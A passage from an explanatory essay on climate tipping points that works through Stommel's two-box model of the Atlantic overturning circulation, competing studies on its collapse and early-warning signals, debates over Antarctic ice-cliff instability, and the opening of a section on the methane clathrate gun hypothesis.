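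The United Nations will produce the next official assessment. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war; France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The Secretary-General named the panel's 21 members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. That leaves little time for new surveys of urban fuel or a full intercomparison, so the panel will probably have to judge the fires on much the same evidence that Los Alamos and its critics disagreed over.

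## Testing for a threshold: the Atlantic overturning circulation

The claim that an Atlantic current could shut down involves a tipping point, whereas cooling after a small nuclear war would increase gradually with the amount of soot. Researchers need separate evidence to establish whether the threshold exists, how near the present ocean is to it, and whether anyone could predict when the ocean will cross it. A researcher can be confident that a threshold exists without knowing where it lies, and can know roughly where it lies without being able to predict the date.

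The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water northward near the surface. In the far north this water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depths of a kilometre or more. Oceanographers measure the AMOC's strength in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres of water per second. RAPID, a line of moored instruments between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, recorded an average of 16.9 Sv from 2004 to 2020, according to *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, Keating's explainer for Carbon Brief. That flow moves about 1.2 petawatts of heat, roughly the output of a million power stations.

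Keating also describes a simulation of Europe with medium greenhouse gas emissions and a collapsed circulation. Cold extremes approached −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo, even though the world as a whole had warmed.

Rain, rivers and melting ice constantly freshen the northern Atlantic, and fresh water is lighter than salty water. The circulation counters this by bringing salt from the subtropics. If it weakens, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes fresher and sinks less readily, and the circulation weakens further. Oceanographers call this positive feedback the salt-advection feedback. A negative feedback opposes it because a weaker circulation also brings less heat, and colder water is denser.

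### Stommel's two boxes

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that the salt feedback can give the same ocean two stable circulations. He modeled the ocean as two well-mixed boxes of water, a warm, salty one for the tropics and a cold, fresh one for the far north, connected by a surface flow and a return flow at depth. The version below assumes that the atmosphere fixes the temperature difference, so only the salinity can change.

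The flow is proportional to how much denser the northern box is than the tropical one. Cold makes the northern water denser and freshness makes it lighter, so

flow = k(αΔT − βΔS)

Here ΔT and ΔS are the amounts by which the tropical box is warmer and saltier, α and β convert them into density, and k relates density to flow. Evaporation in the tropics and rain in the north increase the salinity difference at a steady rate F, while the flow mixes the boxes and reduces it:

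rate of change of ΔS = F − |flow| × ΔS

The absolute value appears because water flowing in either direction mixes the boxes equally well.

A change of units removes the constants. Let y = βΔS/αΔT, the salinity effect relative to the temperature effect, and measure the flow in units of kαΔT, its strength when salinity plays no part. The flow becomes 1 − y. The freshwater forcing in matching units is p = βF/k(αΔT)², and the salt budget becomes

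rate of change of y = p − y|1 − y|

In a steady state the left side is zero, so p = y|1 − y|.

If y is below 1, the northern water sinks, as it does today. With p = 0.16, the equation is then y(1 − y) = 0.16, and its solutions are y = 0.2 and y = 0.8. If y is above 1, salinity outweighs temperature and the flow runs backwards. The equation is then y(y − 1) = 0.16, and y is about 1.14. The same freshwater forcing therefore allows flows of 0.8, 0.2 and about −0.14.

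The state at y = 0.8 is unstable. If y rises slightly to 0.85, the flow removes the salinity difference at a rate of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.13. That is less than the 0.16 that the forcing adds, so y keeps rising until it reaches 1.14. If y falls to 0.75, the removal rate is 0.19, so y keeps falling until it reaches 0.2. By the same test, small disturbances at 0.2 and 1.14 die away.

| Freshwater forcing p | Strong flow (stable) | Middle state (unstable) | Reversed flow (stable) |
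|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| 0.26 | none | none | −0.21 |

The product y(1 − y) cannot exceed 0.25, its value at y = 0.5. At p = 0.25 the strong flow, still at half its full strength, merges with the unstable state. For larger p, only the reversed flow remains. Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a saddle-node bifurcation.

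The table also shows hysteresis. Suppose p rises slowly from 0.16 to 0.26 and then falls back. As p rises, the flow declines from 0.8 to 0.5 and then drops to −0.21. When p is back at 0.16, the flow is −0.14 rather than 0.8, because the ocean is still in the reversed state. The strong flow returns only when p falls to zero.

The feedback factor from the first section is y/(1 − y) in this model. It is 0.25 at p = 0.16, 0.67 at p = 0.24 and exactly 1 at the threshold.

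### Does the real ocean have a threshold?

Modellers search for Stommel's threshold by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic of a simulated ocean, which they call "hosing". Keating describes an intercomparison in which six modelling groups hosed eight climate models. After hosing at 0.3 Sv, the overturning circulation recovered in half of the models and stayed weak in the others. The threshold therefore appears in some full climate models as well as in Stommel's two-box model, but its position varies a good deal.

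*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reported the first such collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) used the same model and put the threshold at about 0.5 Sv of added fresh water, about 65 times what the Greenland ice sheet now releases. The researchers attribute this large distance to known errors in the model's salinity and think the real ocean is closer to the threshold.

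Their 2024 paper proposed a way to check this against observations. When the circulation carries fresh water out of the Atlantic across its southern boundary, any weakening leaves more fresh water behind, and the salt feedback operates. In the simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the collapse. Reanalyses, which combine observations with a model, indicated that the real transport was on the same course. But in the 2026 paper, two of the three researchers write that the indicator is valid only for an ocean close to equilibrium and is not useful during rapid climate change, which weakens the claim in the 2024 paper's title.

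Hosing also differs from the trigger people worry about, because greenhouse gases warm the ocean surface as well as freshening it. A threshold in fresh water need not imply a threshold in temperature. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed a simulated world by up to 10 °C and then cooled it. The circulation weakened enough to meet the usual definition of a collapse, but it did so nearly in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly during the cooling. A system with hysteresis would not behave this way, and the team concluded that their model had not tipped.

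Opinion on whether the real ocean has two stable states has shifted somewhat. The review *Atlantic overturning* (2023) called it unclear whether the circulation could flip between its "on" and "off" modes. Keating cites a 2026 review that describes the evidence for two stable states as broader than before and places the present ocean in the range where both are possible. A freshwater threshold is therefore well supported in models, but it is still an open question whether there is a threshold in warming.

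### The rate of warming

Researchers had estimated that a collapse would begin at about 4 °C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. Van Westen and colleagues (2026) question whether any single temperature can serve as the threshold. They first added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to their simulated Atlantic to offset the model's excessive stability, then raised carbon dioxide at three rates.

When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, it took 1,750 years to quadruple. The world warmed by 5.5 °C, and the circulation kept going. At both 2.5 and 5 ppm a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.6 ppm a year.

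The density of the water explains this. Under slow warming, the deep Atlantic became lighter along with the surface, so surface water could still sink. Evaporation made the Atlantic saltier and retreating sea ice exposed more water to the cold air, which also helped surface water sink. Under fast warming, the surface became lighter before the deep water did, and surface water could no longer sink.

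Stommel's boxes, with their fixed temperature difference, cannot reproduce a collapse that depends on how fast conditions change. When the salinity difference y is 0.5, the flow removes it at a rate of 0.25, so y cannot rise past 0.5 while p stays below 0.25, however fast p rises. The researchers therefore built a five-box model in which a warmer northern ocean receives less fresh water. This protects the circulation, but the protection grows only as the ocean warms, and the ocean warms more slowly than the air. In their example, the circulation continued through 5 °C of warming at 0.01 °C a year but collapsed when the same warming came five times faster.

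In the two fast runs, the circulation collapsed at almost the same warming, although one run was twice as fast as the other. For anything like today's emissions, a temperature limit would therefore have worked nearly as well as a rate limit, so the runs do not show that only the rate matters. The critical rate lies between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, a wide range. The outcome also depends on how much fresh water is added. Under one medium-emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv added and recovered with 0.18 Sv.

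Jennifer Mecking, an oceanographer who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the study was not enough by itself to set a safe rate of climate change. The Live Science article, *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, also states that the circulation collapsed in the slow run after 5.5 °C of warming, but the researchers' preprint reports that it remained stable to the end of that run.

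### What counts as a collapse

In February 2025, newspapers reported a finding that the Atlantic overturning circulation was unlikely to collapse this century. Six months later, another team found that the circulation shut down in every high-emissions run they examined. The two findings are compatible, and both came from the same generation of climate models.

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reported a reassuring result from 34 models under extreme greenhouse gas and freshwater forcing. According to The Independent, the circulation weakened by 20 to 81 percent over 90 years but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean pull deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount of water has to sink elsewhere. The Atlantic circulation could stop entirely only if the Pacific took over the sinking. A Pacific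 circulation appeared in almost all the models, but it was too weak to take over. Two months later, *Author Correction* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) specified that a collapse this century meant a weakening to below 6 Sv.

Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objected on the day the paper appeared. His post *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (Stefan 2025) calls the disagreement one of semantics. Winds alone keep a weak, shallow overturning going after the deep, density-driven part has stopped. Earlier authors called that state a collapse, whereas Baker's team counted it as continued circulation. Nobody had predicted a fall to zero, and the effect on Europe's climate is much the same either way. He is right about the semantics, though the paper added an explanation of what sustains the remaining flow.

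Rahmstorf was also a co-author of the alarming study, *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 20 simulations from ten models, continued to 2300 or 2500. The study defines a shutdown as the flow at the depth of its twentieth-century maximum falling below 6 Sv and the northward flow beneath the surface layer falling below 2.5 Sv. All nine models run with high emissions met both conditions, as did two of the nine run with low emissions.

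Most of the model runs stop at 2100, so the team extrapolated from the longer ones, in which every circulation that fell below about 10 Sv by 2100 later shut down. The team applied this threshold to the shorter runs to estimate the shares that would shut down by 2300. The paper's conclusions misstated these shares, and Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, corrects them to 70 percent with high emissions, 37 percent with medium and 25 percent with low. Because the models are not a random sample of possible oceans, these shares of model runs are not probabilities that the real circulation will shut down.

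| Study | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | a complete stop, or a fall below 6 Sv this century | no complete stop; a fall below 6 Sv unlikely |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | loss of the deep circulation by 2300 or later | in all nine high-emissions models |
| Van Westen and colleagues, 2026 | the start of a decline to a weak state | at about 2 °C under fast warming |
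| Guo and colleagues | whether the circulation recovers when the world cools | it recovers, even from "collapsed" strength |

"Weakening" describes how far the flow has fallen, "collapse" usually means that it has fallen below a chosen level, and "tipping" means that its own dynamics now sustain the decline. In the simulations by Guo's team, the circulation collapsed without tipping. It can also tip long before it collapses. Van Westen told Keating that a simulated circulation might still be at 12 Sv in 2100 and already be heading for collapse.

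### Choosing models by their fit to observations

The models differ so widely that researchers try to find out which to trust. They look for something measurable today, such as the saltiness of part of the Atlantic, that correlates with future weakening across the models. They fit a line through the models, mark the measured value on it, and read off the corresponding weakening. Climate scientists call this an observational or emergent constraint.

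Portmann and colleagues applied a refined version in 2026, described in climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* They combined several observations using ridge regression, a fitting method that penalises large coefficients to reduce the influence of chance patterns among a few dozen models. They tested it by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it. For medium emissions, the raw models projected a weakening of 32 percent by 2100, give or take 37. The constraint changed this to 51 percent, give or take 8.

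There are reasons for caution about this striking gain in precision. Leaving out a model tests whether the method can predict that model, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share, and most of them omit the growing melt from Greenland. In 2025, Bonan and colleagues used a different constraint, based on how the circulation's depth and the density of the water determine its strength. They found a weakening of 18 to 43 percent, even with very high emissions. The two ranges meet only at 43 percent, so they cannot both be as reliable as their widths suggest.

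The difference between Portmann's and Bonan's projections matters because of the 10 Sv rule. Portmann's weakening of 43 to 59 percent, applied to RAPID's average of 16.9 Sv, would leave between 9.6 and 6.9 Sv. That is below the 10 Sv at which every extended run went on to shut down, but above the 6 Sv that Baker's team call a collapse. Bonan's range would leave between 13.9 and 9.6 Sv, almost all of it above 10 Sv. Combined with the rule, Portmann's result would mean no collapse by 2100 and a probable one afterwards, while Bonan's would leave the later outcome open. This comparison is rough because the studies measure weakening from their own baselines and the rule is based on only 20 runs.

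Some news reports confused the size of the weakening with the chance of a collapse. Channel 4 News put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown this century at over 50 percent but, as climatetippingpoints.info points out, the study's 51 percent was how much the circulation was expected to weaken. Rahmstorf had told a newspaper that he considered an eventual shutdown more than 50 percent likely, but this was his own judgement, not a result of the study.

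For years, most specialists suspected that climate models made the overturning circulation too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, ask whether the latest models might make it too unstable. Some of these models warm too much for a given amount of carbon dioxide and respond too strongly to the removal of air pollution, and either error could make the simulated circulation collapse when the real one would not.

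The simulated shutdown happens in steps. First, warmer air over the northern Atlantic takes less heat from the water. Deep convection, the winter mixing that carries dense surface water down a kilometre or more, then stops within 20 to 30 years. The store of dense water along the western edge of the deep Atlantic drains away over about another 50 years, and the deep current fades with it. Meanwhile, two positive feedbacks reinforce the decline. The weakening flow brings less salt north, and without mixing, fresh water stays trapped at the surface.

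Each link can be tested. A model whose ocean is too strongly layered in the convection regions would lose convection too early, and comparison with measured temperature and salinity profiles can reveal the excess layering. Eddies too small for most of these models to represent might alter the path from convection to the deep current. The two researchers do not claim that the models are too unstable. Drijfhout, who led the 2025 shutdown study, is testing his own result where it is most likely to fail.

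### Has the weakening begun?

RAPID's record shows a decline in the circulation, but detecting a trend caused by the climate probably takes 30 to 70 years of data. Keating cites a 2025 paper that found a decline of about 1 Sv per decade between 2004 and 2023 (range 0.4 to 1.6). Drijfhout and colleagues give 0.8 Sv per decade and call the trend barely significant, if at all. Much of the drop came in a few years around 2010, and simple models driven by the wind reproduce most of the variation in that period. The current through the Florida Straits, which forms part of the circulation, has hardly changed in four decades of measurement.

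Researchers need an indirect sign of the circulation's strength in earlier decades. One is the "cold blob", a patch of ocean south of Greenland that has cooled while almost everything around it warmed. Rahmstorf and others attribute it to a weaker circulation delivering less heat. In a 2021 reconstruction from sediments and other natural archives, the circulation was at its weakest in a thousand years.

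In 2025, Jens Terhaar and colleagues rejected surface temperature as a guide to the circulation's strength because it tracked the circulation poorly in the climate models they examined. The heat that the northern Atlantic gives off to the air tracked it much better over decades. This is because heat that the current carries north must eventually leave the water. Using estimates of this heat loss, they found no decline in the circulation between 1963 and 2017. Rahmstorf replied that nobody has measured the heat loss directly over the whole region. The estimates come from reanalyses, whose long-term trends are uncertain, while ships and satellites have measured surface temperature directly.

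Both objections are reasonable, since Terhaar's sign has the better physical link to the circulation but Rahmstorf's has the better data. Both sides also rely on climate models to estimate the circulation's strength from their signs. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks conclude that ocean observations can't yet confirm or refute a weakening, though they list other changes, including temporary stops in Labrador Sea convection between 2021 and 2023.

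We would learn less about the threshold from settling this dispute than the public argument implies. In Stommel's model the flow weakens smoothly from 1 to 0.5 before it abruptly collapses, while in the simulations by Guo's team it weakens much further without an abrupt collapse, so a confirmed decline would be consistent with both.

### Early-warning statistics

Some researchers try to detect the threshold from how the circulation fluctuates. The idea follows from Stommel's equation, in which a small displacement of y from the strong-flow state fades at a rate of 1 − 2y, which equals √(1 − 4p). The rate is 0.6 at p = 0.16, 0.2 at p = 0.24, and zero at the threshold. The system therefore takes longer to recover as it nears the threshold, which scientists call critical slowing down.

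Weather constantly disturbs the ocean. When the ocean recovers slowly, the effects of these disturbances accumulate and its fluctuations grow. With random disturbances of constant size, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it triples between p = 0.16 and p = 0.24. Successive values also become more alike. The autocorrelation between measurements one unit of scaled time apart rises from 0.55 to 0.82 over the same range. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the standard warning signs of an approaching threshold.

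Estimates of the recovery rate at several times can also yield a date for the threshold. The square of the rate is 1 − 4p, which falls in a straight line if p grows steadily, so one can extend the line to find when it reaches zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used essentially this method on sea surface temperatures from the region south of Greenland, as a proxy for the circulation. They estimated a collapse between 2037 and 2109, most likely around the middle of the century.

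Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that neither the data nor the assumptions can support such a date. The extrapolation assumes that a threshold of the expected kind exists and that pressure on the system will keep growing as before. One region's temperature may not represent the whole circulation, since other processes also make it fluctuate. Early ship measurements were also sparse, and researchers later filled the gaps by calculation, which can change the record's variance and autocorrelation even when the ocean has not changed.

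Simulations support the objection. When van Westen and colleagues applied the statistical signs to the simulated collapse they published in 2024, whose date they knew, the result depended on which years they analysed. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) did find the signs in a full climate model up to 250 years before a collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and RAPID began only in 2004.

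Chance also limits how well a shutdown can be predicted. One of the models in the shutdown study ran a medium-emissions scenario 14 times from slightly different starting conditions. The circulation shut down in two runs and recovered in the others. Researchers interpret this as random variation pushing the ocean past a threshold when it is already close to it. If the real ocean behaves the same way, even perfect knowledge of the threshold and of future emissions would give only the probability of a shutdown. Under fast warming, the ocean may also tip without first slowing down in the way textbooks describe.

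Researchers can also watch convection directly. It stops when the surface water has become so fresh that it stays lighter than the water below even at its freezing point, and oceanographers can calculate this critical salinity. But according to Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, the surface generally reaches it at about the time convection collapses, so watching for it gives no early warning.

Niklas Boers, who published an early study of these signals in 2021, told Keating that the circulation has become less stable and that nobody can say when it might tip. His claim about stability depends on the same imperfect records as the predicted tipping dates, but it requires much less from them.

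### What the IPCC has said about 2100

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, once called an abrupt collapse of the circulation before 2100 very unlikely, meaning a probability below 10 percent. Its 2021 report states with "medium confidence", a grade for the quality and agreement of the evidence, that no such collapse will happen. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026), none of the latest models showed one, but the panel lowered its confidence from "high". It feared that the circulation was too stable in the models, which also left out the increasing melt from Greenland.

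The same report rates it very likely that the circulation will weaken this century. The average projected weakening by 2100 is 24 percent with low emissions and 39 percent with very high emissions, but the report assigns low confidence to the exact amounts.

The panel defines "abrupt" as taking less than about 30 years. The shutdowns that Drijfhout and colleagues found take 50 to 100 years and finish after 2100, so both their speed and their timing put them outside the panel's statement. The team still asks the panel to stop treating a shutdown as a low-likelihood event in its next report. Their figures don't establish a probability for the real ocean, and the team acknowledges that the models' errors could bias the estimated risk either way. But the figures do show that 2100 is a poor cutoff, because a circulation that tipped in 2060 and fell below 6 Sv in 2140 would not contradict the panel's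 statement.

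## Checking against the past: ice cliffs and methane hydrates

Instruments have monitored the Atlantic circulation for barely two decades, too short a time to show how it behaves near a threshold. Researchers can check claims about some other mechanisms against past periods of natural warming, using evidence from old shorelines, sea-floor mud and polar ice.

How strongly past evidence supports a mechanism depends on what else could have produced that evidence. A record is merely compatible with a mechanism if rival mechanisms could easily have left it too, whereas a distinctive trace is one that only the mechanism would leave. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the mechanism operated divided by its probability if the mechanism did not. A ratio near 1 gives little reason to change one's mind, however well the evidence fits.

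Researchers have tested two claims against evidence from the past. One is that Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse one after another and raise sea level by a metre within a century. The other is that frozen methane under the sea floor could escape in a burst and cause rapid warming.

### From ice shelf to ice cliff

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on bedrock far below sea level. Where a glacier reaches deep water, its end floats as an ice shelf, and the line where it lifts off the bed is the grounding line. The shelf presses against the sides of its bay and slows the ice behind it. Marine ice-cliff instability would begin with the loss of this shelf:

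1. Warm seawater thins the shelf from below, or meltwater fills the crevasses on top and forces them open, until the shelf breaks up.
2. The break-up exposes a cliff at the grounding line.
3. If the cliff is too tall for the strength of the ice, it collapses.
4. If the ice behind it is as thick or thicker, the next cliff collapses too, and the front keeps retreating.

Where the bed slopes down inland, the fourth link is a positive feedback, because each new cliff is taller than the last. The retreat would stop when the front reached shallower ground or a new shelf formed.

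A second process, marine ice-sheet instability, can remove the same ice without cliffs collapsing. As a grounding line retreats down a slope into thicker ice, the ice flows out faster, which thins the glacier and moves the line further back.

Glaciologists have observed parts of the chain, but nobody has observed a cliff collapse that keeps itself going. The Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated within six weeks in 2002. Crane Glacier, which the shelf had held back, then flowed three times as fast and ended in a cliff about 100 m tall.

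### The height limit

Bassis and Walker (2011), in *Upper and lower limits on the stability of calving glaciers*, derived the greatest stable height from a balance of forces. The weight of the ice pushes outwards at the cliff face, and the air in front offers almost no resistance. For a cliff of height H standing on dry land, the average shear stress in the ice is

stress = ½ρgH

where ρ is the density of ice, 920 kilograms per cubic metre, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The cliff fails when this stress exceeds the strength of the ice, so

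greatest height = 2 × strength / ρg

If ice has a strength of 1 megapascal, the limit on cliff height is about 220 m. Crevasses carry no load, and by a standard estimate they cut through half the ice, which lowers the limit to about 110 m. Real ice cliffs rarely exceed 100 m.

Water in front of the glacier pushes back against the ice, so the full formula multiplies the stress by 1 − (ρw/ρ)(D/H)², where D is the depth of the water and ρw its density. For ice just thick enough to rest on the bed, the stress is ½ρg times the height above water. The limit of roughly 100 m therefore applies to the part of such a glacier above water, with about a kilometre of ice below the surface.

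*Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) repeats the limits of 220 m for intact ice and 100 m for crevassed ice. These limits are less certain than their long use suggests, because they are proportional to the assumed strength of the ice. Bassis and Walker note that crevasses observed on glaciers suggest a strength below half a megapascal, which would halve both figures. The formula also doesn't give the speed of retreat, which the forecast for this century depends on.

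### Tuning a model to ancient seas

Robert DeConto and David Pollard's older ice-sheet model melted too little ice in past warm periods. In the Last Interglacial, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, sea level was 6 to 9.3 m higher than today, and an estimated 3.6 to 7.4 m of that must have come from Antarctica. The model produced about 1 m from Antarctica. For the Pliocene, about three million years ago, it produced 7 m, while some reconstructions put the total rise at 10 to 30 m.

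*Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) added the two missing processes: the break-up of ice shelves by meltwater and the collapse of ice cliffs. In the model, cliffs began to fail when they stood 80 m above water, and at 100 m the ice front retreated 3 km a year.

Three of the model's settings were unknown: how fast the ocean melts the ice shelves, how far meltwater deepens crevasses, and how fast cliffs can retreat. The two researchers tried four values of each, 64 combinations in all, and kept those that reproduced both ancient sea levels. When they required Antarctica to have added 10 to 20 m to sea level in the Pliocene, 15 combinations passed, and under very high emissions these gave 105 ± 30 cm of sea-level rise by 2100. When they required 5 to 15 m, 29 passed and gave 64 ± 49 cm. The Pliocene target, from three million years ago,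 is uncertain, and lowering it by 5 m reduced the forecast for 2100 by about 40 cm.

The two warm periods also test different links. During the Last Interglacial, the air over Antarctica was too cold for much surface melting, and the simulated retreat came mainly from a warmer ocean. Testing the links that were new in 2016 therefore depended mostly on the Pliocene, whose sea level is much less certain.

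In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability*, Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) asked how many other settings would have passed. They built an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the ice-sheet model, to try far more than 64 combinations. They also added satellite measurements of ice loss from 1992 to 2017 and widened the accepted ranges to allow for errors in the model itself.

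Of the versions with collapsing cliffs, 55 percent matched all three periods, compared with 51 percent of those without them. If these shares are treated as likelihoods, their ratio is 1.08, which should move a reader from even odds on the mechanism to about 52 percent. Edwards and colleagues therefore concluded that the data neither confirm the mechanism nor rule it out. News coverage put more weight on the size of the forecast. *Studies shed new light on Antarctica’s future contribution to sea level rise* (McSweeney, 2019) reported that the 2016 figure was probably an "overestimate".

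After the team widened the Pliocene range by 5 m, every run of the original model fell inside it, so the Pliocene provided no evidence against any version. The team had reasons for this leniency, including a paper arguing that Pliocene sea level is effectively unknown, but the near-tie is partly a result of it.

DeConto, Pollard and colleagues (2021), in *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea-level rise from Antarctica*, reached the opposite conclusion from Edwards's team, using an improved model and a Pliocene sea-level target of 11 to 21 m. They started with 196 parameter combinations and ruled out 33 using satellite data, another 44 using the Last Interglacial, and another 10 using the Pliocene. Without collapsing cliffs, their model matched the satellite era but could not reproduce either ancient retreat. They attributed the disagreement to the lower Pliocene range that Edwards's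 team used in 2019.

| Study | Pliocene target for Antarctica | Collapsing cliffs | Central estimate for 2100, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConto and Pollard | 10–20 m | yes | 105 cm |
| DeConto and Pollard | 5–15 m | yes | 64 cm |
| Edwards and colleagues | 5–15 m, widened for model error | yes | 79 cm |
| Edwards and colleagues | 5–15 m, widened for model error | no | 21 cm |
| DeConto and colleagues | 11–21 m | yes | 34 cm |

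Ice cliffs had little to do with the lower forecast of 2021. DeConto and colleagues attribute it to better model physics and a corrected climate simulation, which together delayed the start of surface melting by about 25 years. This change to an early step in the mechanism affected the forecast for 2100 more than the whole argument about the Pliocene did. Their forecasts for later dates remain large, with a median sea-level rise of 1 m by 2125 and 9.6 m by 2300.

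The statement that their model requires collapsing cliffs is also weaker than it sounds, because a different model might not. The 2021 paper lists two alternatives: seawater melting the ice from below, upstream of the grounding line, and different rules for how glaciers slide over their beds. It objects that the physics of the first is doubtful and that nobody has tested the second against realistic ancient climates.

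Ancient sea levels also cannot show whether an ice collapse took decades or centuries, however accurately their height is measured. Shorelines record only how much ice melted over thousands of years. When the team doubled the maximum speed of cliff collapse, from 13 to 26 km a year, the simulated Last Interglacial lost no additional East Antarctic ice, because the vulnerable ice in West Antarctica had already gone and the climate was too cool to destabilize the rest.

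### Does one collapse lead to the next?

Because the evidence from the past was inconclusive, researchers studied the physics of each step in the mechanism. Ice cracks under a sudden load but flows under a slow one. Clerc, Minchew and Behn (2019), in *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves*, calculated how this affects the height limit for cliffs. A 90 m cliff would fail only if its ice shelf disappeared in under an hour. If the shelf took longer than a few days to disappear, and even Larsen B took weeks, the ice would have time to relax and the limit would rise to about 540 m.

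DeConto and colleagues accept that slowly exposed, undamaged cliffs might exceed 500 m, but they answer that the ice at a glacier's front is full of cracks, and that in models with realistic flaws, cliffs as low as 60 m can fracture. The disagreement on this link is about how damaged the ice would be. Minchew told MIT News that the worst scenario based on cliff failure would probably not happen, but he warned that there are "plenty of other ways to get rapid sea-level rise".

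The ice behind a tall cliff has nothing holding it back, so it speeds up, stretches and thins, and the next cliff may be lower. In simulations, Bassis, Berg and colleagues (2021, *Transition to marine ice cliff instability controlled by ice thickness gradients*) found that this thinning can slow or stop the cliff's retreat, but that the retreat becomes catastrophic where the ice thickens steeply inland.

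Floating debris may also slow the collapse of ice cliffs. In a doctoral dissertation, Schlemm simulated the loss of ice shelves in the Amundsen region of West Antarctica. This loss alone raised the simulated sea level by 0.7 m in a century through ice-sheet instability. The additional rise from collapsing cliffs ranged from less than 0.1 m, if the fallen ice jammed together and pressed firmly against the ice front, to more than 2 m.

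Marine ice cliff instability would matter most this century at Thwaites Glacier, which is about 120 km wide and retreating on a bed that deepens inland. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, tested the mechanism there with three ice-sheet models. They replaced the 2016 rule for cliff failure with one derived from detailed simulations of breaking ice. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 m high remain standing, and above that height the speed of collapse rises steeply.

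In the first experiment, they removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for 100 years. The front stayed almost where it was. The grounding line sits on a ridge only about 500 m below sea level, so few stretches of cliff were taller than 135 m. Even those lost at most 6 to 7 m a day, or about 2.4 km a year, while the glacier sped up by as much as 3 km a year. A front retreats only where ice breaks off faster than the glacier flows forward, and that rarely happened.

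In the second experiment, they forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a basin more than a kilometre deep, and then removed the floating ice. Much of the new cliff exceeded 135 m. The cliff retreated slightly for a couple of years, then stopped because the ice upstream had thinned during the forced retreat. In further runs, the team had to multiply the collapse rate by 25 to start an unstoppable retreat.

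These simulations are the best evidence so far against a runaway at Thwaites before 2100. The team made pessimistic assumptions about the loss of the ice shelf and ignored the braking effect of debris, but used a rule for cliff failure that may underestimate collapse. Its developers call it conservative because it may set the failing height too high and the rate too low, and it leaves out other ways in which icebergs break off. The simulations also held the climate constant, so they do not test how increasing meltwater would affect the crevasses. Nor do they rule out ice-sheet instability, which could still drain the region over several centuries.

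### A storyline in the Sixth Assessment

Ice-cliff collapse might double the sea-level rise projected in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, but the case for it rested largely on one model. The panel left it out of the main projections, which give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m from all sources by 2100 under very high emissions. It described a separate low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, in which the rise approaches 2 m by 2100 and could exceed 15 m by 2300. The panel had low confidence in the storyline's figures and assigned it no probability.

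This treatment suits people who plan for rare extremes. The owner of a tidal barrier that must last a century needs to know how bad the outcome could be, even if it is improbable. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration made the same point when it announced the 2024 results. But readers may mistake the storyline for a forecast. Morlighem and colleagues call the storyline's high rates speculative and want modellers to re-evaluate projections that include cliff collapse. Their study weakens the case for rapid sea-level rise by 2100 much more than the case for it by 2300, which their simulations did not reach.

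### The clathrate gun

Methane hydrate, also called clathrate, is an ice-like solid in which cages of water molecules hold methane. It is stable only in the cold and under pressure, so it occurs mostly in sediments beneath several hundred metres of water and in some places under permafrost. Estimates of the carbon it holds commonly exceed a thousand billion tonnes. Warming can break hydrate down and release methane, a strong greenhouse gas, so in principle the process is a positive feedback.

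James Kennett and colleagues set out the "clathrate gun" hypothesis in 2003. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by many degrees within decades, and methane in the air rose each time. They proposed that hydrate built up on the continental slopes during cold periods, which loaded the gun, and that a pulse of warmer water then released the methane. As evidence they cited fossil shells from the Santa Barbara Basin, off California, whose carbon was unusually low in the isotope carbon-13, as is the carbon in methane made by microbes.

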